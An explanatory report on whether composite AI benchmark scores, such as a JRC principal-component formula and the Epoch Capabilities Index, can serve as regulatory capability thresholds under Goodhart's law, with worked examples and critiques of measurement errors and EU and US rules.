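# Goodhart's Law and Composite Benchmark Scores as Regulatory Measures of AI Capability

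## What a composite capability score is and why regulators want one

A composite capability score is a single number that combines an AI model's results on several tests. Researchers and companies use these scores to compare models, and some regulators and their advisers now want to use them to decide which models should be subject to legal duties. A law of that kind needs a threshold on some measurable quantity. Any quantity used this way is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to track what it is meant to measure less well once rewards or penalties depend on it.

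Suppose a regulator wants to know which models can do the work of a competent programmer. That ability is the target capability. The regulator cannot watch every model do every programming job, so it needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one it cannot measure directly. It picks two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. The first has 200 programming exercises, which a model passes if its code runs correctly, and the second has 100 mathematics problems with known answers. A model that passes 160 of the exercises and solves 60 of the problems gets 80% on the first benchmark and 60% on the second. If both count equally, its composite score is 70. If the law sets the threshold (the score at which a duty begins to apply) at 65, the duty applies to this model but not to one that gets 70% and 50%, for a composite score of 60.

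Nearly every one of those steps could have been different. Mathematics is in the score because people who are good at it tend to be good at programming, which may or may not be true of a machine. The equal weighting and the figure of 65 are conventions. The exercises are short and self-contained, unlike most programming jobs. The regulator is relying on a correlation between the score and the ability it cares about.

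### Three versions of one law

Charles Goodhart, an economist then advising the Bank of England, wrote about a correlation of this sort in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). Studies of British data had found a fairly stable relation between the money stock, incomes and interest rates, and policymakers in the early 1970s hoped to use it to control the money stock. The relation then broke down. Goodhart concluded, half in jest, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

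The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social indicators, such as crime figures and school test results, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more weight decision-makers put on an indicator, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. A school test may be decent evidence of learning when teachers teach normally, but once raising scores becomes the goal of teaching, the test loses value as evidence and the teaching gets worse too.

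The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's Law its best-known wording in a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims. Goodhart's is that a relation between two quantities can break down without any cheating, because banks and borrowers adapt to a new policy. Campbell adds that the activity itself is harmed, and he treats both effects as matters of degree, which Strathern's sentence does not.

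Under Goodhart's version, benchmark results that have risen and fallen together across existing AI models may stop doing so once legal duties depend on them, because developers produced that pattern before any such duty existed. Campbell's version adds the concern that developers will choose what to train, or leave untrained, with the score in mind. Strathern's version, read literally, is too strong to be much use to a regulator, because a score that loses some accuracy may still be better than the available alternative, which so far has mostly been a count of arithmetic operations.

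### Why the law counts computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission says this threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, for a reporting duty. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since written 10^26 into statutes. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

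Compute has several advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on), then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore uses about 10^25 operations, which is the European threshold. Training at that scale is too expensive to happen by accident, and it leaves records such as invoices, chip hours and electricity bills. Small firms and university groups stay well below the threshold and can establish this without testing their models. For years, larger training runs also generally produced more capable models.

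But compute measures what a developer put in, and the regulator cares about what came out. At least three developments have loosened the link.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. The AI Act's recitals (the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law) partly address this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic data toward the total. It is unclear from the recitals whether the total also includes the computation used to train the large model, which is usually greater than the amount used to generate the data.

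Better training methods have the same effect more slowly. Suppose that each year, improvements halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 1.25 × 10^24, an eighth of the threshold. The threshold would still cover a large but inefficient model that nobody considers advanced anymore.

A threshold based on training compute also misses the effects of computation at the time of use and of the software around the model. A model can do far better when it reasons at length before answering than when it answers at once, though its training compute is the same. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's tests and risks by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a test in which models had to speed up a low-level piece of code. Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190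 times faster inside Anthropic's standard scaffold, the program that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold.

The AI Act allows for much of this. Its recitals describe 10^25 floating-point operations as an initial threshold that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with benchmarks and indicators of capability.

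### The openings in the European Act

Under Article 3(64) of the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it can do at least as much as the most advanced general-purpose models on record, so the standard rises as those models improve. Article 51 gives two ways a model can be classified as having "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, secure them, and report serious incidents.

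Under the first route, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A model above the compute threshold is presumed to have them, so the regulator doesn't have to prove capability case by case, but a provider may argue that its model is an exception. Under the second route, the Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. These include benchmarks and evaluations, the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, and the model's reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union is presumed to have high impact because of its reach. The annex does not name any benchmarks or assign any weights.

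The Commission could use a composite score as a second presumption alongside compute, or as evidence when it designates a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. A provider could also cite a low score as grounds for an exception. The Commission could introduce such a score under Article 51(3), which empowers it to change the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any such act, so the compute presumption remains the only numerical test for capability.

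The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), published in 2025, does, however, contain a detailed proposal for such a measure. This JRC proposal, written by outside experts, combines results on four benchmarks into one weighted score. The benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH-level-5 (the hardest tier of a set of competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A statistical procedure derives the weights from the results of existing models, 33 of them in the published table.

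The experts propose using a reference model's score as the threshold, which suits the moving standard in Article 3(64) rather well. The enforcement authority would choose that model on legal, policy and risk grounds, so the formula alone does not determine who falls under the law. The experts also want a multidisciplinary group to oversee the benchmarks, and a revision every six months. That is fast for a legal instrument, and it suggests they expect any given set of tests to become outdated quickly.

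None of this is binding. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025), another study in the collection, includes the standard notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

### A classified threshold in the United States

The American federal government has gone further towards measured capability, through a classified process. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, deals mostly with defending government networks and critical infrastructure. Section 3, on new AI models, directs several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the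 National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute figure.

Designation has modest formal consequences. Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building meets the threshold. If it does, they may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the section rules out any reading that would authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) argues that the arrangement amounts in practice to a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. That may turn out to be right, but the order gives the government no power to block a model's release.

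It is unclear whether the benchmark exists yet. The order allowed 60 days, so the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the date for defining covered frontier models. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". That framework covers how companies and agencies deal with each other, and the order treats it separately from the benchmarking process. The official did not say that the agencies had finished the tests or set a threshold.

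*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), citing people who had seen the framework, reports that it describes a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of the last two. It excludes open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If this account is accurate, capability alone does not decide coverage, because an open model could match a closed one on every test and still not be covered. Five weeks later, one source described the working definition to Axios as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". According to *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026), which quoted that source, how to define covered models was still undecided.

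These sources are unnamed, and people outside the NSA may not know what the classified part contains. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had still not released the framework. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the order offers no public definition of the term, and objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and rules on each model. It is also not public whether the agencies combine their test results into one number. They could instead require a model to pass a particular test, or leave the verdict to a panel.

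No law in force appears to tie a duty to a public composite score. The EU and California currently use a count of operations instead. The AI Act permits a benchmark-based measure, and the JRC proposal outlines one. The American order relies on a benchmark that nobody outside government can inspect, and its consequences are voluntary.

### How one company already uses an index

The closest thing to a composite score with consequences comes from company practice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary commitments about when a model's abilities call for stronger precautions. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The fear is a feedback loop in which each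 model helps build the next one faster.

Anthropic used to test for this with a suite of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be accelerating research much. The suite stopped working for this purpose once models passed nearly all the tasks, so the company added an index with Claude Mythos Preview. The index is a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite score from the research organisation Epoch AI that estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together. Anthropic's version, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and Anthropic warns that its values are not comparable with Epoch's public ones.

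The company looks at how fast the score rises. It takes the models that set a new high, chooses one of them as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier. A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress, and 2 would mean that scores were climbing twice as fast as before. For Mythos Preview the ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. A third-party summary of the card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists the three results:

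| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All three show an upward bend, but its size is less certain. The largest ratio depends on a single model beyond the breakpoint, and Mythos Preview's score is uncertain because most of the available benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because a different and equally reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

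Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, even though a ratio near 2 resembles the doubling in the policy. The policy concerns acceleration caused by AI, which the company treats as ruled out if the index shows that general progress has not sped up. If progress has sped up, someone still has to find out why.

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI was not the cause. First, it interviewed the staff involved and traced the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from earlier models. This is the most direct evidence, but the company concedes that it is also the hardest to substantiate in public. Second, the slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI help came from its predecessors, and the new model's own contribution would show up only in later models. The same delay makes a rising index a late warning.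 Third, staff reported that the model made them roughly four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. Fourth, early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own tended to prove overstated when someone checked them.

The decision was based mainly on the judgement of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, not on the index. Staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and the officer judged that it was not close to replacing them. Anthropic described this judgement as informed but hard to explain to outsiders, and was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

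Anthropic has continued to use the index. It placed its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, about one point above the line fitted to its earlier models, compared with almost six points for Mythos Preview. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 has an AECI section, as does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. In the latter, Anthropic judges that the model's effect on the pace of the company's research is in line with current trends. In the card for Claude Opus 5, it also found no dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

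## How test results become one number

The JRC's *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* shows how a regulator could get from test results to a verdict, with the numbers for each step. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) choose a set of benchmarks, run 33 models on them, and put the results on a common scale. They then look for the weighted sum that spreads the models out most, and set the threshold at the score of a reference model. They call this a mock example with many known failures, meant to show that the approach is possible. A real version would have to be far more rigorous.

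### Choosing and running the tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that are widely accepted, general, public and affordable. They suggest a rough limit of $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time. A benchmark must also not be saturated. They define a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the ceiling.

The published formula uses the four benchmarks named earlier. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, physics and psychology, with up to ten possible answers each. GPQA-diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, hard enough that one can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 has problems from school mathematics competitions, each with one definite answer. In each of HumanEval's 164 tasks, the model reads a description of a function and writes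 the code, and it passes if the code gives the right outputs on a set of test cases.

The suggested basket also includes subsets of SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real faults in open-source software, and of MLE-bench, where it works on machine-learning competitions. Both test whether a model can carry out a long task with tools. The proposal recommends including at least one such test, but the worked formula has none. By May 2025, its authors also thought it plausible that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models. The three best HumanEval results in their table, 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, don't quite meet their definition of saturation.

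The proposal also fixes the test conditions. The model reasons step by step before it answers and sees no worked examples. Because its answers vary somewhat from run to run, the tester averages three runs on every question-and-answer benchmark except MMLU-Pro, which needs only one. The mock example seems to have skipped the averaging. All but two of the GPQA-diamond results in the table correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 198, as single runs would but averages of three mostly would not.

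The two exceptions belong to Llama 2 models from Meta. Both are 39.3%, the average of the whole column. Hobbhahn and colleagues say they filled a few gaps with a statistical method, presumably including these two.

### The direction of greatest spread

The weights come from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces the many columns of a table with a few weighted sums of them, chosen to preserve as much as possible of the differences between the rows.

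On a chart of two tests, each model is a dot, with its result on one test measured along the bottom and its result on the other up the side. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line through the cloud along which the dots are most spread out. A model's position along that line is its score on the first principal component, or PC1. The calculation is the same with four tests, although a four-dimensional cloud can't be drawn.

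The columns need a common scale before they can be combined. Otherwise a test could dominate just because its results are widely scattered. The analyst standardises each result by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically lie from the mean. For example, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, got 43.9% on GPQA-diamond. The mean was 39.3% and the standard deviation about 15 points, so GPT-4o's standardised result is 0.30 standard deviations above the mean.

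If z₁ to z₄ are a model's standardised results, PCA looks for weights w₁ to w₄ that make the variance of

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

as large as possible across the models, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Without that condition there would be no answer, because doubling every weight always increases the variance.

For two standardised tests with correlation r, equal weights of 1/√2 give the sum a variance of 1 + r, while putting all the weight on one test gives a variance of 1. If the correlation is 0.8, the equally weighted sum has a variance of 1.8 out of a possible 2, and no other choice does better. PCA gives large weights to tests that agree with the rest of the set and a small weight to a test that disagrees, regardless of how important that test is.

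The four benchmarks in the JRC table follow the general pattern about equally closely, so their PC1 weights are nearly equal. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret PC1 as "general capabilities", though it accounts for 69% of the variance in the table.

### From weights to a formula

Anyone who wanted to score a new model could standardise its four results and apply the PC1 weights. It is easier to do the division once and build it into the coefficients. Each coefficient is the PC1 weight divided by the column's standard deviation, and a constant at the end takes care of the means. Let M, G, L and H stand for a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as fractions, so that 73.5% is 0.735. The formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues arrive at is then:

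**Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25**

The coefficients look much less equal than the weights behind them. The published table and weights allow anyone to reconstruct the steps in between:

| Benchmark | Mean result | Standard deviation | PC1 weight | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 57% | 20 points | 0.53 | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | 39% | 15 points | 0.50 | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | 45% | 22 points | 0.50 | 2.30 |
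| HumanEval | 73% | 23 points | 0.47 | 1.98 |

GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient because the models' results vary least on it, so a gain of one percentage point is larger relative to the spread. The constant makes a model with average results on all four tests score about 0. A model that is one standard deviation above average on each of them scores about 2. The highest score in the table is 3.11, for OpenAI's o3-mini.

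The experts then set a threshold, using GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model. GPT-4o scores 0.993, and nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach that level. The experts call the choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and say that by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic.

In the tiered version of the proposal, a provider wouldn't always have to run every test. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is assumed to lack high-impact capabilities and needs no further testing. Other models must then score at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 before the provider runs the remaining, more expensive tests and computes the composite score. These percentages are also illustrative.

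### A near miss

The model just below the threshold is Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, with a score of 0.942. Here is the formula applied to both models:

| | GPT-4o result | Contribution | Mistral Large result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 1.911 | 69.7% | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 43.9% | 1.436 | 41.9% | 1.370 |
| MATH-level-5 | 47.6% | 1.095 | 55.6% | 1.279 |
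| HumanEval | 90.2% | 1.786 | 86.6% | 1.715 |
| Total minus 5.25 | | 0.977 | | 0.926 |
| Published score | | 0.993 | | 0.942 |

Both totals are 0.016 below the published scores because the printed coefficients are rounded. This matters because the proposal expects providers to put their own results into the formula. With the printed coefficients, GPT-4o scores 0.977, which is below the 0.99 threshold it is used to define. A regulator would have to publish the coefficients to more decimal places, along with a rule for rounding.

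The gap between the two models is 0.051 either way. Mistral Large scores eight points higher in mathematics and somewhat lower on everything else, and the formula offsets the gain against the losses. Dividing 0.051 by the GPQA-diamond coefficient of 3.27 gives 0.016, so a gain of about 1.6 percentage points on that one test would close the gap. The test has 198 questions, so three more correct answers would leave Mistral Large about 0.002 short, and a fourth would take it over. Under a law that used this threshold, whether Mistral had to meet the extra duties for models with systemic risk would depend on those few answers, unless the regulator had other grounds for designating the model.

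### A false low reading

DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reasons at length before it answers, ranks 31st, near the bottom of the table, with a composite score of −2.66. According to Hobbhahn and colleagues, it constantly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer, so the tests recorded failures where its reasoning may have been good. It scored 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, where blind guessing would have earned about 25% because each question has four options.

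The error is large. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-R1 at 139.7 on the ECI, about 11 points above the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model that probably belonged well above the threshold therefore came out far below it. In the tiered version, it would have failed at the first stage because its MMLU-Pro result was 49.9%. If a law attaches duties to high scores, such an error releases the provider from those duties, and the provider has little reason to report it.

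The experts suspected that the table contained more such cases. One possible case is QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which got 80.5% on HumanEval but 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, again well below guessing. Errors can also make a score too high. The table gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 8.3% on MMLU-Pro but 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. That mathematics score is either an error or another missing score that was filled in.

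A faulty run also affects other models' scores, because the means, standard deviations and weights all come from the same table. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1, scored below 25% on HumanEval, and they account for about three quarters of the variance in that column. Without them, its standard deviation would fall from 23 points to about 10. Since the formula divides by the standard deviation, these four results lower HumanEval's coefficient for every model. At least one of the four is not genuine, though some of the others may be.

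### How the Epoch index works

The JRC method needs every model to take every test. That is manageable with 33 models and four benchmarks, but impractical over several years, because new benchmarks replace those that have become too easy, and nobody goes back to run the new ones on forgotten models. The ECI deals with this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its original version, which adapts item response theory from educational testing. Examiners use this technique to compare students who sat different exams.

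The index assumes that each AI model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. A model should score 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal, more when its capability is higher and less when it is lower. The relation follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

**Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly results rise around the halfway point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

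| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 more to do the same on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at telling apart two models near its level of difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capability.

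The curve flattens at both ends, so very high and very low results contain little information about capability. One more point of capability raises the expected score on ARC-AGI by about five percentage points when the score is around 50%, but by only one when it is around 95%. A model with a near-perfect score might therefore be slightly or vastly too good for the benchmark.

A model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty and slope can't be observed directly. They have to be inferred from test results, and a result of 60% could come from a weak model on an easy test or a strong model on a hard one. Benchmarks taken by more than one model make it possible to tell these cases apart. If one model took an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another took the medium one and a hard one, their results on the medium benchmark show which model is stronger, and their other results then show how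 the easy and hard benchmarks compare with the medium one. With hundreds of such overlaps, a computer can search for the values that together best reproduce all the results.

Ho and colleagues chose the values by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores, and added a small penalty to keep the values from becoming extreme. The scale is still arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI now fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 140 therefore means only that a model scores halfway between those two.

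Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which yields a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one. It publishes the mean of that range as the ECI, along with a 90% interval. The interval matters considerably for the near miss in the JRC table. Epoch AI gives the May 2024 version of GPT-4o 128.80 and the November 2024 version of Mistral Large 128.77, and both intervals run from about 124 to 131, so this evidence doesn't establish which of the two is more capable. Later versions of GPT-4o score 129.05 and 129.36, so the choice of version changes the score by more than the gap between the two companies' models. The JRC table doesn't specify a version and lists its reference model only as "gpt-4o".

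### Missing results and moving scores

Ho and colleagues used data on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 results, but they had 1,324, or about a fifth. The ECI is calculated from only the available results, taking into account how hard each benchmark is. According to the latest count in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index scores 264 models using 59 benchmarks.

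Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model, since an estimate from one or two would be nearly worthless. Under the stricter rule in the methodology, four results must lie between 10% and 90%, where the curve is steep enough to be informative. Epoch also adjusts the raw results for guessing. On a test with four options, where guessing earns 25%, a result of 40% becomes 20%, because the model has covered a fifth of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. If a model has several results on the same benchmark under different settings, Epoch keeps the best. That offers some protection against failures like DeepSeek-R1's, as long as someone ran the test properly at least once.

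Missing test results are harmless only if they are missing for reasons unrelated to how the model would have scored. Developers choose which results to publish and may leave out the bad ones. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that this could bias the index, but says that Epoch's own test runs and independent leaderboards reduce the effect because they report both good and bad results.

Because the calculation estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, a model's score can change even if nobody has modified or retested it. Suppose a model got 60% on a benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, which corresponds to a capability of about 144. Several strong new models then do worse on that benchmark than their other results would predict. The calculation raises the benchmark's estimated difficulty to 143, and the old 60% now corresponds to a capability of about 147. If a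 legal threshold were set at 145, the old model would now be above it.

Real scores also change, though usually by less. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-R1 138.0 and GPT-4.5 136.5 in an edition with 147 models. By September 2026, the scores were 139.7 and 137.6. New data can't fully explain the increases, because Epoch had also changed its statistical method and begun to combine results from different settings.

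### Would a plain average do?

A plain average of the four benchmarks in the JRC table ranks the 33 models in almost the same order as PC1. Only four of the 528 pairs of models change order, and all four involve models in 21st place or lower. The same nine models rank at or above GPT-4o, and Mistral Large is still just behind it, with a mean score of 63.5% against 63.8%.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this. All four benchmarks run from 0 to 1, their spreads are similar and their PC1 weights are nearly equal, so PCA has little to correct. The proposal includes a simplified version with weights of about 0.25 each, and recommends it if the authority wants the simplest reasonable approach. PCA would be more useful with a mixed set of measures, such as percentages alongside minutes or dollars, where a plain average would be meaningless. In the JRC example, PCA mainly provides a reason for the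 weights that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which test matters most. It is debatable whether this is an advantage, since the law is concerned with some abilities more than others.

The ECI differs much more from a plain average. Suppose one model has taken only an easy benchmark, with difficulty 120, and scored 90%, while another has taken only a hard one, with difficulty 150, and scored 40%. A plain average puts the first model far ahead. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the logistic curve puts the first model at about 142 and the second at about 146. Adding a hard test to the set also lowers every model's plain average, so a fixed threshold would become stricter.

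Whoever picks the tests still influences the score under both PCA and the ECI. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight in their index, even if every model's answers stayed the same. A plain average has the same defect, and so does PCA, because two near-identical columns are strongly correlated and pull PC1 towards them.

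The plain average has an advantage over the ECI because a provider can work it out on paper. The JRC formula needs only a pocket calculator. An ECI score depends on other models' results, so a provider that wants to know whether its new model will cross a threshold has to rerun the whole calculation, and the next update could still change the answer.

A regulator could avoid this by fixing the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes for a set period. *Domain-specific ECI* describes how Epoch AI does something similar for its separate indices of mathematics and software engineering, taking these values from the general index and estimating only the models' capabilities. With fixed values, old scores would not change, and a provider could compute a new score from its own results with a short program. But any mistakes in the values would also remain until the next revision. Ho and colleagues think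 they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. A model that did well on one of these would therefore get a higher score than it deserved.

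## What one general score leaves out

In the JRC table, PC1 accounts for 69% of the variance, and Hobbhahn and colleagues put the second and third components at 18% and 6%. Together the three account for 93%, but this total is high partly because four tests yield only four components. If the tests had nothing in common, each component would account for a quarter of the variance, and any three would still account for 75%.

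### The other 31%

The second component mostly separates models that do relatively well on HumanEval and MMLU-Pro from models that do relatively well on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. That could be a real difference between kinds of models, but the table is too faulty to tell. Some of what the general score leaves out here is bad measurement. More than half of the variation along the second component comes from three models with suspect results: QwQ-32B-Preview and the two Llama 2 models, one of which scored zero on three of the four tests. Without those three and DeepSeek-R1, the first component's share of the total variation would rise to about 78%.

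Other differences look genuine. Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same composite score, 0.49 and 0.52. Opus scored 44.4% on the science questions of GPQA-diamond and Llama scored 35.9%, but in mathematics Llama scored 45.2% and Opus 37.7%. A regulator who cared mainly about scientific knowledge would rank Opus well ahead.

These percentages apply only to abilities that the four tests measure. PC1 could explain all the variance in the table and still be a poor guide to whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone culture a virus. Hobbhahn and colleagues similarly warn that coding benchmarks would be useless for assessing biological capabilities.

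A general score can help predict an untested ability if the two are correlated, but even a strong correlation leaves substantial differences between models with the same score. If the correlation between the composite score and skill at cyberattacks were 0.8 across all models, the score would account for 64% (0.8²) of the variance in cyber skill. The other 36% would remain among models with identical scores, so the standard deviation of their cyber skill would be 0.6 (√0.36) times that of all models. If these differences follow a bell curve, about one model in six would be better at cyberattacks than its score predicts by at least 0.6 of the standard deviation across all models.

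The prediction is worse near a threshold, where the models are similar. If these models' scores are only a third as spread out as those of all models, and the errors stay the same size, a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.4. The JRC table covers models from Llama 2 to o3-mini, a range so wide that almost any two tests of ability will agree fairly well, but a regulator has to decide about models that are much closer together.

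Developers create some of these differences on purpose. They can train a model heavily on security work, or remove dangerous material from its training data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that such filtering was effective and selective in open biological models that work with proteins, though further training might undo it. The result may not carry over to chatbots, which are less specialised, but if it does, two models with equal general scores could differ greatly in biology. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its field.

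### Why one number works as well as it does

There is still a good case for a general factor, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects seem unrelated. Hobbhahn and colleagues report that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found three components that explained 97% of the variance in benchmark results and tracked the computation used in training. Earlier, Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) had each found between one and three dominant factors. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that capability has few dimensions and depends fairly little on which tests are used, though they add that the populations of models and benchmarks are volatile.

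Cyber results partly support this view. AISI found in July 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On the general ECI, GLM-5.2 is about seven months behind the first closed model to score as high, and DeepSeek V4-Pro is about eight and a half months behind. Estimating the cyber gap from the general scores would therefore have overstated it a little.

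It is less clear why the results correlate. One possibility, raised in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, is that companies make sure each new model improves in many areas, though the work behind each improvement is largely separate. If so, the correlation reflects what companies choose to work on, and it would weaken if a company put most of its effort into one field. A correlation that came from a shared underlying ability would probably remain.

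Some researchers have tried more dimensions. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a rebuilt ECI that measures four abilities instead of one, including "fluid intelligence", and includes tiers of human test-takers alongside the models. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which placed the humans slightly differently and moved the dates at which AI would overtake them by a few months to years. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a method that rates individual test questions on 18 dimensions and builds a capability profile for each model. Such a profile would show what a single score hides, but a law based on it would need a rule for turning 18 numbers into a decision.

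### The general and cyber trends in 2026

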